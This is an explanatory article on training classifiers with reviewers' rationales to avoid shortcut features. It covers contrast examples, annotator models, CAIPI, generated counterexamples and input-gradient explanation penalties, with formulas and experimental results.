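# Training classifiers on reviewers' explanations

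## Why labels alone leave a classifier free to learn the wrong feature

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "keep" or "remove" for a comment, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. Developers usually build one from labelled examples, which are past inputs that a person has categorised. Training on reviewers' explanations adds the person's reason for the label. Researchers call this reason a rationale, and it can be marked words, a code ticked on a form or a written sentence. They use rationales mainly to keep a classifier from relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the speed of a customer's payments in a fraud system. The first experiments, on film reviews, date from 2007.

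### How labels train a classifier

A classifier is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a probability for each category. Training software runs the formula on a labelled example and computes a loss, a number that is small when the correct category received a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the correct label got a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 when it got 0.1. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The procedure doesn't take into account why a label is correct, so it can settle on any parameters that give the correct labels high probability.

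Developers check a trained classifier on a test set, usually examples that they held back at random from the same collection as the training data. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right, but it misleads when one category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 comments are abusive, a classifier that flags 60 comments, 30 of them abusive, is right 95% of the time, and so is a classifier that flags nothing. The F1 score distinguishes them by combining precision (the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 0.50 for the first classifier) with recall (the share of abusive comments that are flagged, here 0.60). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives the first classifier 0.55. The second scores 0 by convention.

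Accuracy on training and test images does not show which features a classifier used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small dataset of images, each containing a star or a moon. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules therefore label every image correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. All three also work on every image in a test set drawn the same way. A standard three-layer network learned position, and when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing.

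Position is a shortcut in this dataset, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the reason for it, so it fails when conditions change. The second test, with the shapes moved, is a form of out-of-domain testing, which uses data from a different source or setting than the training data. This is the standard way to catch a shortcut, provided that the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the new data. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

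Breaking an ordinary test set into groups can expose the same kind of fault. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to recognise toxic comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy fell to 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities mentioned in comments. They also found that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a suspicious correlation in the data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second was strongly associated with the label "contradiction" (an odds ratio of 10), but neither of the two models they tested depended on that pattern.

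### Ties between rules, and labels that reward the wrong one

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Choices unrelated to the task then determine which model it returns. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, language and medical prediction, changing only details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random steps of training), and found that models with equal scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Such differences can affect individual people, as in the lending example from *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), where one model may refuse a loan that another, no less accurate, would grant.

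A classifier may learn the same rule on every training run even when another rule fits the labels equally well. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made tiny colour images that two rules sort equally well: whether the four corner pixels match, and whether the three pixels at the top middle all differ. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted it, so retraining it and looking for disagreement between runs would have missed the other rule.

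The best-known medical example, which involves no tie, comes from a mid-1990s research project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who died, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

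A less accurate system in the same project produced readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital treatment their risk is much higher. A hospital that followed the model could have sent them home. The team reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same rule, perhaps along with others that nobody could see, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. There they could simply change the weight on asthma. (Ross and colleagues retell the case as a prediction of readmission; the original target was death.)

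More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the asthma rule, and using the rule would have improved a model's score on a test set from those hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues therefore distinguish such cases from ties, where several models score equally well, because here the model with the best score has to include the misleading feature. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) attributes the problem to the labels, which recorded deaths under the care patients actually received, while the hospital needed to know the risk if everyone received the same care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that an insurer forecasting its costs would be right to keep the rule.

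If two rules fit the labels equally well, a rationale can lead the classifier to the better one without lowering its accuracy on familiar data. But if the wrong rule fits the labels better, a classifier that follows the doctors' rationale will score worse on the hospital's own records, and a developer who looks only at that score will conclude that the rationale made the classifier worse.

### What a reason adds

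*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that a label with two possible values gives one bit of information. That is the maximum, reached only when both values are equally likely. About 11% of the pneumonia patients in the 2015 dataset died, so each label there carried about half a bit on average. One bit can at best halve a set of equally likely candidate rules. Twenty labels could therefore cut a million candidates to about one, but only if the candidates disagree about the labelled examples. Shape, size and position predict the same label for every star and moon in the training set, so even ten thousand labels would eliminate none of them. A reviewer who adds "because of its shape" eliminates both size and position.

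The field's central idea is that a reason can rule out some of the rules that the labels permit. For example, when Ross and colleagues marked the corner pixels of the colour images as irrelevant and penalised the network for responding to them, it learned the top-middle rule from the same labels. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that when many models perform equally well on familiar data but differ on other data, the remedy is more information about the task.

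Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out when this should help. In their framework a reason becomes a constraint on how a classifier may respond to its inputs, and training looks for the lowest error among the classifiers that approximately satisfy it. Leaving out a term for sampling luck, and the small slack that comes from checking the constraint on a limited number of examples, their guarantee has this form:

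error on new data ≤ error of the best permitted classifier + 2 × complexity of the permitted set

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some member of the set could match purely random labels. For the sets analysed here, it falls as the number of training examples grows. A constraint makes the permitted set smaller, so the second term drops and fewer labels are needed for the same guarantee. The first term can rise, because a constraint that is too tight may exclude every good classifier. A reviewer's reason therefore saves labels to the extent that it narrows the choice of classifiers, but reduces accuracy to the extent that it is wrong. The formula is an upper limit and does not predict the accuracy of any particular model. It also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so the guarantee does not extend to a changed setting.

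### Three forms of rationale

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, catalogued 65 datasets of human explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Structured explanations include chains of facts that lead to an answer, but the useful kind for moderation or fraud work is a reason chosen from a fixed list. *LiTEx* (2025) provides such a list, with eight categories of reasoning for judgements about how two sentences relate.

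Suppose a moderator removes the comment "Muslims like you should not be allowed to vote here." The reason could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the moderator records |
| --- | --- |
| Highlight rationale | Marks on "Muslims" and "should not be allowed to vote" |
| Structured rationale | The policy code "calls for excluding a protected group" |
| Free-text explanation | "It would take the vote from people because of their religion. Naming the religion is fine by itself, and the writer isn't quoting someone else in order to object." |

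A highlight is easy to use in training because it is tied to particular parts of the input, but it carries very little information. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, point out that it conveys only the importance of input elements, with no causes or knowledge of the world. The two highlights in the example do not show that "Muslims" counts against the comment only in combination with the demand. A classifier that learns to weigh both heavily might remove "Muslims in our town opened a food bank." The moderator also cannot highlight the missing quotation, because it is not on the page. Hancock and colleagues note that highlights cannot easily express the absence of a word or the presence of at least two words. Highlights on pictures can be ambiguous too. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues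 (2022) imagine a highlighted red sports car, where the relevant fact could be that it is a car, a sports car, or red.

Unmarked words are ambiguous too. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, researchers usually ask annotators for enough evidence to support the label, and seldom for all of it. Someone who marks "extraordinarily horrendous" in a film review may stop there and leave "not going to waste any more words on it" unmarked, although it is also evidence that the review is negative. A training method that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant would then wrongly teach the classifier to ignore the second phrase.

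A fixed list can include a code for an absence or a combination, such as "slur, not in quotation", and codes are easy to count and compare across reviewers. But reviewers cannot record anything the list leaves out, and a code alone does not show where in the comment the evidence lies. In free text, reviewers can record all of this, including context, meaning the other facts about a case that determine what a surface feature means there. However, software must then turn an ordinary, perhaps vague, sentence into something that can change a classifier's parameters.

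### Reading a classifier's side of the comparison

To train a classifier directly on a reviewer's highlight, developers often need a comparable record of which parts of the input the classifier relied on. An attribution method provides this by scoring how much each part contributed to the model's output.

The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. If raising one input by 0.01 lifts the predicted probability of fraud from 0.800 to 0.803, the gradient for that input is about 0.3. A large gradient, positive or negative, means that a slight change in that input would alter the prediction. Gradients take little computation, but they require a model with smooth outputs and inputs that can vary continuously. For text, developers compute gradients with respect to the lists of numbers that represent words. Ross and colleagues note that gradients can also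 be uninformatively small when the model's prediction is far from switching to another class.

Attention weights exist only in certain networks, including the transformers behind current language models. Such a network updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights set the proportions. A word with a large weight may still have little effect on the final answer, because later layers can leave its contribution unused or cancel it. The weights are therefore not a reliable measure of importance, although they can look like shares of it because they add up to one.

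Other attribution methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one part at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on them, and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used four attribution methods, including occlusion, to compare networks in pools of 100 that differed only in the random parts of training. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy averaged about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Even when two networks gave the same answer for an input, their highest-scoring features could differ. The researchers treat this as evidence that the networks relied on different features, but warn that it does not prove different internal mechanisms.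 The same caution applies to any claim that a classifier now relies on the right words.

### Who supplies the reasons

Crowd workers, hired online for small tasks, wrote or marked most of the explanations in Wiegreffe and Marasović's catalogue. They highlighted phrases in about 20,000 posts for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, while students did the same for a smaller set of personal attacks. Experts annotated some specialised material, such as the clinical trial reports in Evidence Inference. In working systems, the obvious people to provide explanations are those who already make the decisions, such as moderators, fraud analysts and clinicians. Doctors, for example, explained the asthma rule once the modellers showed it to them. These reviewers know context that crowd workers lack, so results from crowd data may understate how much their explanations could add. But even a reviewer who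 labels correctly can explain badly, and Hartmann and Sonntag stress that explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than assigning it.

Reviewers normally give these reasons only during training, and they don't have to explain every example. The penalty that Ross and colleagues devised, for instance, has no effect on an input without annotations. Once in use, the classifier receives only the new comment or payment. The exception is a design that first produces an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. It needs an explanation for each new case too, but the model generates it, having learned how from human explanations.

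## Building extra training examples from highlighted evidence

The oldest way to train on highlights is to build extra examples from them. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) marked the passages that justified each film review's label. For each marked passage, they made a “contrast example”, a copy of the review with that passage deleted. They required their classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, which had less evidence for the label.

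### The contrast constraint

Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. Here the features were the 17,744 words and punctuation marks that occurred at least four times in the collection. A total above zero means a favourable review and a total below zero an unfavourable one. An ordinary SVM tries to put every training review on the correct side of zero by a margin of at least 1:

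y × (w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

In this formula x lists which words the review contains, w lists the weights, and w · x is the review's total score. The label y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The slack ξ, which is never negative, measures how far the review falls short of the margin. Each contrast example adds a second requirement:

y × (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ × (1 − ξ′)

Here v lists the words left in the copy, μ is the required drop in score, and ξ′ is the shortfall as a fraction of μ. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

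½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξ) + C_contrast × (sum of all ξ′)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C and C_contrast set the price of each kind of shortfall. The copy doesn't need a label of its own. A review that has lost one compliment may still be favourable, and the classifier is free to score it that way as long as the score drops.

Suppose an annotator highlights "acting is superb" in a favourable review that reads "I saw it in December. The acting is superb." Favourable reviews in this collection often mention December, and training on labels has produced a weight of 0.9 for "December", 0.2 for "superb" and 0 for everything else. (This example ignores the real system's scaling of each review to a standard length.) The review scores 1.1, which satisfies the ordinary requirement. The copy, "I saw it in December. The", scores 0.9, a drop of 0.2. If μ is 0.5, ξ′ must be at least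 0.6, which adds a penalty of 0.6 × C_contrast. Raising the weight of "superb" to 0.5 removes the penalty.

The word "December" appears in both the original and the copy, so its weight cancels out of the drop. The constraint therefore encourages the classifier to rely on the evidence, but can affect the shortcut only indirectly. With "superb" at a weight of 0.5, the review reaches the margin even if the weight of "December" falls to 0.5, and the penalty on large weights favours that reduction unless other reviews still depend on the word.

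Dividing the second requirement by μ gives it the same form as the first, with (x − v)/μ in place of x, so the team could give these scaled differences to a standard SVM program as extra training examples.

### What the highlights bought, and what they cost

One of the researchers highlighted 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews, marking an average of 8.55 passages in each. The team kept the other 200 for testing. With 1,600 training reviews, contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. When only half of the 1,600 were highlighted, accuracy was 91.7%.

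Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary SVMs on parts of the reviews. SVMs trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than those trained only on the rest of the text, and both did worse than SVMs trained on the full reviews. The unmarked text apparently contained a lot of evidence too. The contrast-example method can still work in that case, because it never treats an unmarked word as irrelevant.

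To measure how much time highlighting adds, two of the researchers and two paid students labelled some reviews without highlighting and others with it. Highlighting multiplied the time per kilobyte of text by about 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 for the four people. At a factor of two, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long to prepare as 1,600 reviews with labels only. Training on the highlighted set gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the larger set. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 gave 89.2%, in roughly the time needed to label 1,200 reviews. These margins are small for a test set of 200 reviews, and the team did not establish that extra highlights were significantly more useful than extra reviews. Highlighting would be a much worse use of time for the student who took 4.5 times as long.

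The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the highlights help a classifier learn from limited data, but it can't show whether the classifier stopped using a shortcut that worked throughout the collection.

### Modelling the person who highlights

Contrast examples treat every highlight alike, although people highlight in different ways. Some mark single words and others whole sentences, and the four people in the timing study averaged between 5 and 11 passages per review. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the contrast examples with a probabilistic model of how a person chooses what to mark. Across all training reviews, it looks for the values that maximise the product of

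p(label | review, θ) × p(highlights | review, label, θ, φ)

θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the annotator's habits. The first factor is an ordinary classifier. The second is the probability that a person with habits φ would have highlighted exactly these words if θ were the true weights. This probability is higher when the highlighted words have large weights in favour of the label, so training can raise the product by moving θ towards weights that make the highlights more probable.

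In one fitted model, a weight of 0.13 on "succeeds" made the odds of that word being highlighted in a favourable review seven times those for a word with zero weight. Conversely, if an annotator keeps marking "succeeds", its weight is probably high, even where the labels leave this unclear. The annotator's habits, represented by φ, account for the rest of the highlight. An annotator who prefers whole phrases will highlight "the" and "is" along with "superb", and the model can attribute those marks to φ without giving "the" a large weight. Zaidan and Eisner deliberately left out habits tied to particular opinion words, because the model could otherwise have attributed every mark on "great" to a habit of marking that word, without changing the word weights, θ.

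The two factors also needed balancing. A hundred reviews supply a hundred labels but about 74,000 marked-or-unmarked decisions. When the researchers gave both factors full weight, the model predicted highlights better but classified reviews worse, so they typically scaled the second factor down to between 1/50 and 1/300.

With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the new method raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%. On the same data, contrast examples raised an SVM's accuracy from 70–72% to 72–75%. The new method's accuracy fell to 71–75% when Zaidan and Eisner interpreted one annotator's highlights using another's habits. On larger training sets, the new method usually stayed ahead of contrast examples, but its lead was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews.

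### CAIPI: correcting the reasons a classifier already uses

In both of these methods, people mark evidence without seeing what the classifier relies on. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, reversed the order. Their procedure, CAIPI, displays the classifier's apparent reasons and asks a user to reject the bad ones. It works as follows:

1. The software trains a classifier on a small set of labelled examples.
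2. It selects an unlabelled input that should be informative, often one on which the classifier is uncertain.
3. It predicts a label, runs an attribution method (LIME in the experiments) and shows the user the input, the prediction and the highest-scoring features.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but rests on the wrong features, the user marks the features that should not count. If both are right, the user corrects nothing.
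5. For each feature marked as irrelevant, the software makes a chosen number of copies of the input. It fills in that feature at random, switches it to another value, or borrows a value from another example of the same class. Every copy keeps the original label.
6. The software adds the input and its copies to the training set, retrains the classifier and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

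For the film review, a user would mark "December", and the copies might begin "I saw it in March" or "I saw it in June", all labelled favourable. A classifier that relies on "December" will score these copies too low, and training will correct this. CAIPI therefore trains the classifier directly against the shortcut, which the 2007 constraint does not do.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small photographs of clothing in ten categories. They had added a patch to a corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the category in the training data but was random in the test data. They compared the copies with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which changes the training loss instead of adding examples.

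| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three copies per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five copies per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

This is much better evidence about shortcuts than the film-review result, because the patch stops being informative in the test images. Training accuracy fell as test accuracy rose, as expected when a classifier loses a feature that fitted the training labels. But no person took part, and the program knew where every patch was and randomised it in every training image, so the figures describe perfect and complete feedback. Adding five copies of each image also made the training set six times as large.

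The copies work better for some classifiers than for others. Teso and Kersting used the colour images of Ross and colleagues, in which a corner rule and a top-middle rule fit the labels equally well. Corrections had little effect on a standard SVM, which could keep using both rules. An SVM variant that favours few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

CAIPI also relies on users to notice when the classifier has a bad reason for a prediction. In a small study, 17 students who knew the correct rule for nine-pixel images watched a classifier's predictions improve over five rounds. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. When the same predictions came with highlights on the wrong pixels, only 12% did. This is encouraging, but real photographs and contracts are much harder to judge than nine-pixel images, and the students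 did not have to supply corrections. The longer preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), warns that a barely trained classifier can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may distract the user, and suggests hiding them for the first few rounds. A later study of plant images, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), used the same copying strategy.

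### Letting a teacher judge generated images

The size of a cell or the tint of a tissue slide is harder to change than a patch of pixels, and an attribution map may not reveal that the classifier uses such a property. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to find these shortcuts. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) For each training image, the generator makes a small, realistic change that switches the classifier's answer. A teacher, who may be a person, compares the two images and decides whether the edited one now belongs to the other class. If it does not, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the procedure adds the edited image to the training set under its original label. It discards edits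 that did change the class, then retrains the classifier.

One of their datasets contains faces with a copyright tag that is usually more opaque on smiling people. When the generator had to turn a serious face into a "smiling" one, it altered the tag. The teacher only has to see that the person still isn't smiling, and nobody needs to identify the tag as the problem. This adds a serious face with an opaque tag to the training set, which had almost none. The method can work even if the original data contain no such faces.

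The researchers measured average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy across the four groups formed by splitting each class into images with and without the shortcut feature. With 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label, average group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6% on the faces and from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue slides whose tint differed by hospital. On a real set of rat ovarian follicles, where size is correlated with the stage of development but does not define it, it rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

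A control experiment tested whether the teacher's judgement mattered. It used synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square decides the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. Feedback from a person improved the classifier, as did feedback from two automated teachers. When a fourth teacher kept or discarded the edited images at random, the classifier fell to chance level, so adding images was not enough by itself. However, the random teacher also kept images whose class had changed but whose labels had not, so the drop mainly shows how much damage bad feedback can do.

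Another comparison comes closer to isolating the benefit of targeted edits. Bender and colleagues used the same kind of generator to vary images without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. This raised average group accuracy on the square images only from 51.1% to 54.9%, while targeted edits with teacher feedback raised it to 94.5%. On three of the other four datasets, the untargeted variations did not change accuracy.

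Nearly all of these results came from an "oracle", a second network that was trained on data without the shortcut and took the place of a human expert. A developer who had such a network would have little need to repair the first one, so the figures show what accurate feedback could achieve. Only the results on the square images used feedback from a person. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also used an oracle when comparing five correction methods on nine versions of these datasets. This method had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine but needed the most computation. On one version of the tissue slides, the average stayed at 75.4% while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

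### Where edited copies fail

Deleting highlighted evidence can leave text that nobody would write, such as "I saw it in December. The". This does little harm to a classifier that only checks which words are present, but one that uses grammar or word order may respond to the broken sentences. Zaidan and colleagues suggested replacing the deleted words with a neutral placeholder when features depend on sentence structure.

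People can avoid the problem by rewriting the text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to revise documents so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. "The acting is superb" might become "The acting is dreadful", with December left in place, so that the month now appears under both labels. Classifiers trained on both the originals and the revisions were less sensitive to irrelevant cues such as a film's genre. A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), reports that such classifiers also seem to do better on out-of-domain data.

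*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) mathematically analyses a weakness of rewriting. Training recovers the right classifier if the workers edit every feature that determines the label. But if they edit only some, the others appear unchanged under both labels and start to look irrelevant. Under certain conditions, the resulting classifier makes more errors than one trained without the rewritten examples.

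Removing evidence is harder in images than in text, because the removed pixels must be replaced with something. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, where an annotator marks the crossing in the middle to distinguish it from a 0. Painting those pixels white or black creates new shapes that the classifier may react to. A generator can make a more natural change, but the results then depend on the generator. When Bender and colleagues substituted three older generators, average group accuracy on the tissue slides was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before correction. Newer generators may at least save time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same feedback loop with a faster one.

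A feature can be easy to edit and still be the wrong one to vary. In the pneumonia data, a program could copy a patient's record, switch asthma from "yes" to "no" and keep the recorded outcome. Such copies would teach the classifier that asthma makes no difference, although asthma raises the risk for patients who are sent home.

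## Penalising a classifier for relying on the wrong features

An explanation loss adds a term to the training objective that penalises disagreement between a classifier's attribution scores and a human rationale. For example, if a reviewer marks "December" as irrelevant in a film review, a high attribution score for that word leads to a high penalty. This method leaves the data unchanged, so nobody has to decide what to replace the unwanted feature with, as they would when making an edited copy.

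### The general objective

Most versions have the same form:

total loss = label loss + λ × distance(attribution scores, rationale)

The label loss is usually cross-entropy. The distance is the explanation loss, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. Developers have four choices to make.

Penalising a classifier for relying on the wrong features requires an attribution method, which scores how much each feature influences a prediction. The penalty depends on these scores and is part of the total loss. Training calculates how that loss changes with each parameter, so the scores must change smoothly with the parameters too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) lists input gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map computed from a late layer of an image network, as prominent choices. LIME isn't suitable, although CAIPI could use it to show features to a person.

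The distance determines what counts as disagreement. A squared difference, for example, penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total. The weight λ determines how much disagreement matters relative to wrong labels. If λ is zero, the classifier trains only on labels, and if it is very high, the labels have little effect. The loss can penalise high scores on irrelevant features, reward high scores on relevant ones, or both.

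### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues chose to penalise input gradients on features marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n, k, d | Counters for the training examples, the classes and the input features |
| y_nk | 1 if k is the correct class for example n, otherwise 0 |
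| ŷ_nk | The predicted probability of class k for example n |
| x_nd | The value of feature d in example n |
| A_nd | 1 if someone has marked that feature as irrelevant in that example, otherwise 0 |
| ∂/∂x_nd | The rate of change as that feature's value changes |
| θ_i | The classifier's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | The weights of the second and third terms |

The first term is cross-entropy, and the third is weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The second term, the explanation loss, takes the rate at which the summed log-probabilities change with each feature, multiplies it by A so that unmarked features contribute nothing, and squares the result so that positive and negative rates count equally.

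In the December review, the weights were 0.9 for "December" and 0.2 for "superb". If a two-class classifier converts their total, 1.1, into a probability p with the formula 1/(1 + e^−total), the probability of "favourable" is 0.75. Swapping the two weights leaves the total, and therefore the probability and the cross-entropy, unchanged, so cross-entropy on this review doesn't distinguish the two versions. The explanation loss is lower after the swap if "December" is marked as irrelevant. In this simple model, the rate inside the brackets is a word's weight times (1 − 2p), so the squared rate for "December" falls from 0.20 to 0.01.

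The team penalised the gradient of log-probabilities because it worked best in practice. The same model shows a likely reason. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the probability itself with respect to "December" is only 0.009, so a penalty on it would barely affect a classifier that was confident because of the shortcut. The gradient of the summed logarithms is −0.88. (With two classes, this version has a blind spot of its own. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the two logarithms change at equal and opposite rates, and the penalty is zero.)

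Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients of relevant features larger, but saw two problems. A good classifier should often have small gradients even on relevant features, because a slight change to a clear-cut case should not alter the answer. Also, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant features should be, whereas those of irrelevant features should be zero.

The marks apply to individual examples, so a reviewer can rule out a feature in one case and allow it in another where the context makes it relevant. The penalty also discourages the classifier from using a marked feature without preventing it from doing so. If a reviewer marks a useful feature by mistake, the classifier can still use it, which would be impossible if the developer had deleted it.

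Developers usually set weights like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-back data. That fails here if the held-back data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size, which happened at around 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one left the classifier doing no better than guessing.

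### Three early experiments

In the tiny colour images, about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, had to be marked to switch the network from the corner rule to the top-middle rule. Only 50 marked images were needed when every small batch of training images included some of them. With intermediate numbers of marks or values of λ₁, the network often used a mix of the two rules.

On the same images, the choice of marks affected how much data the classifier needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 for labels alone. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy on small training sets. The researchers suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

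Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square reveals the digit, and in the test images it is random. The network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. After training on the decoys, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to about 96%.

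The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, is a table of 100 rows, each joining four measurements of a flower to 30 measurements from a breast tumour. Either group helps predict the label. Average test accuracy was 92% with all the columns and 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with those four columns marked as irrelevant had almost exactly the same accuracy with or without them.

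The last two experiments show that the penalty can change a classifier's decisions as well as its attribution scores. However, these were easy cases, because the researchers had inserted the misleading features themselves, knew where to put the marks, and marked every training example. They acknowledge that marks are harder to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little to a person.

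### Finding other rules without annotations

If nobody knows which features are misleading, the same penalty can generate alternatives for an expert to compare. Ross and colleagues call this "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network on labels alone.
2. For each training example, find the features with the largest gradients, typically those at least 67% as large as the biggest.
3. Mark these features as irrelevant and train a new network with the penalty.
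4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had nothing left to use and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored accuracy to the ordinary level without anyone pointing out the grey squares, though by the last round some networks were using the squares again. The procedure does not identify the right rule, so someone still has to examine the networks and choose one.

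Training the networks one after another can also miss rules. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives the example of points on a plane, with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left. Either coordinate alone would separate the classes, but the first network combines both in a diagonal boundary. Both coordinates then have large gradients everywhere, so the procedure marks both and leaves no unmarked feature for the next network to use. Ross therefore proposes training all the networks at the same time.

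### Comparing the choices on photographs

The early experiments tested one attribution method and one distance. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared several of each on two large collections of everyday photographs, using boxes around the objects as highlight rationales.

A small example shows how their four distances differ. Suppose a photograph has four regions and the box covers the first two, but the object fills only the first. The column headings give a classifier's attribution scores for the four regions, scaled so that the highest is 1. Lower values in the table are better.

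| Distance | 1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute difference from the box | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy inside the box | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sum of squared scores outside the box | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the share of positive scores inside the box ("Energy") | −0.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

From the first column to the second, the classifier stops using the region outside the box, and every distance improves except cross-entropy. From the second to the third, its score for the background inside the box rises. This improves the first two distances, even though the background may be irrelevant, but not the other two.

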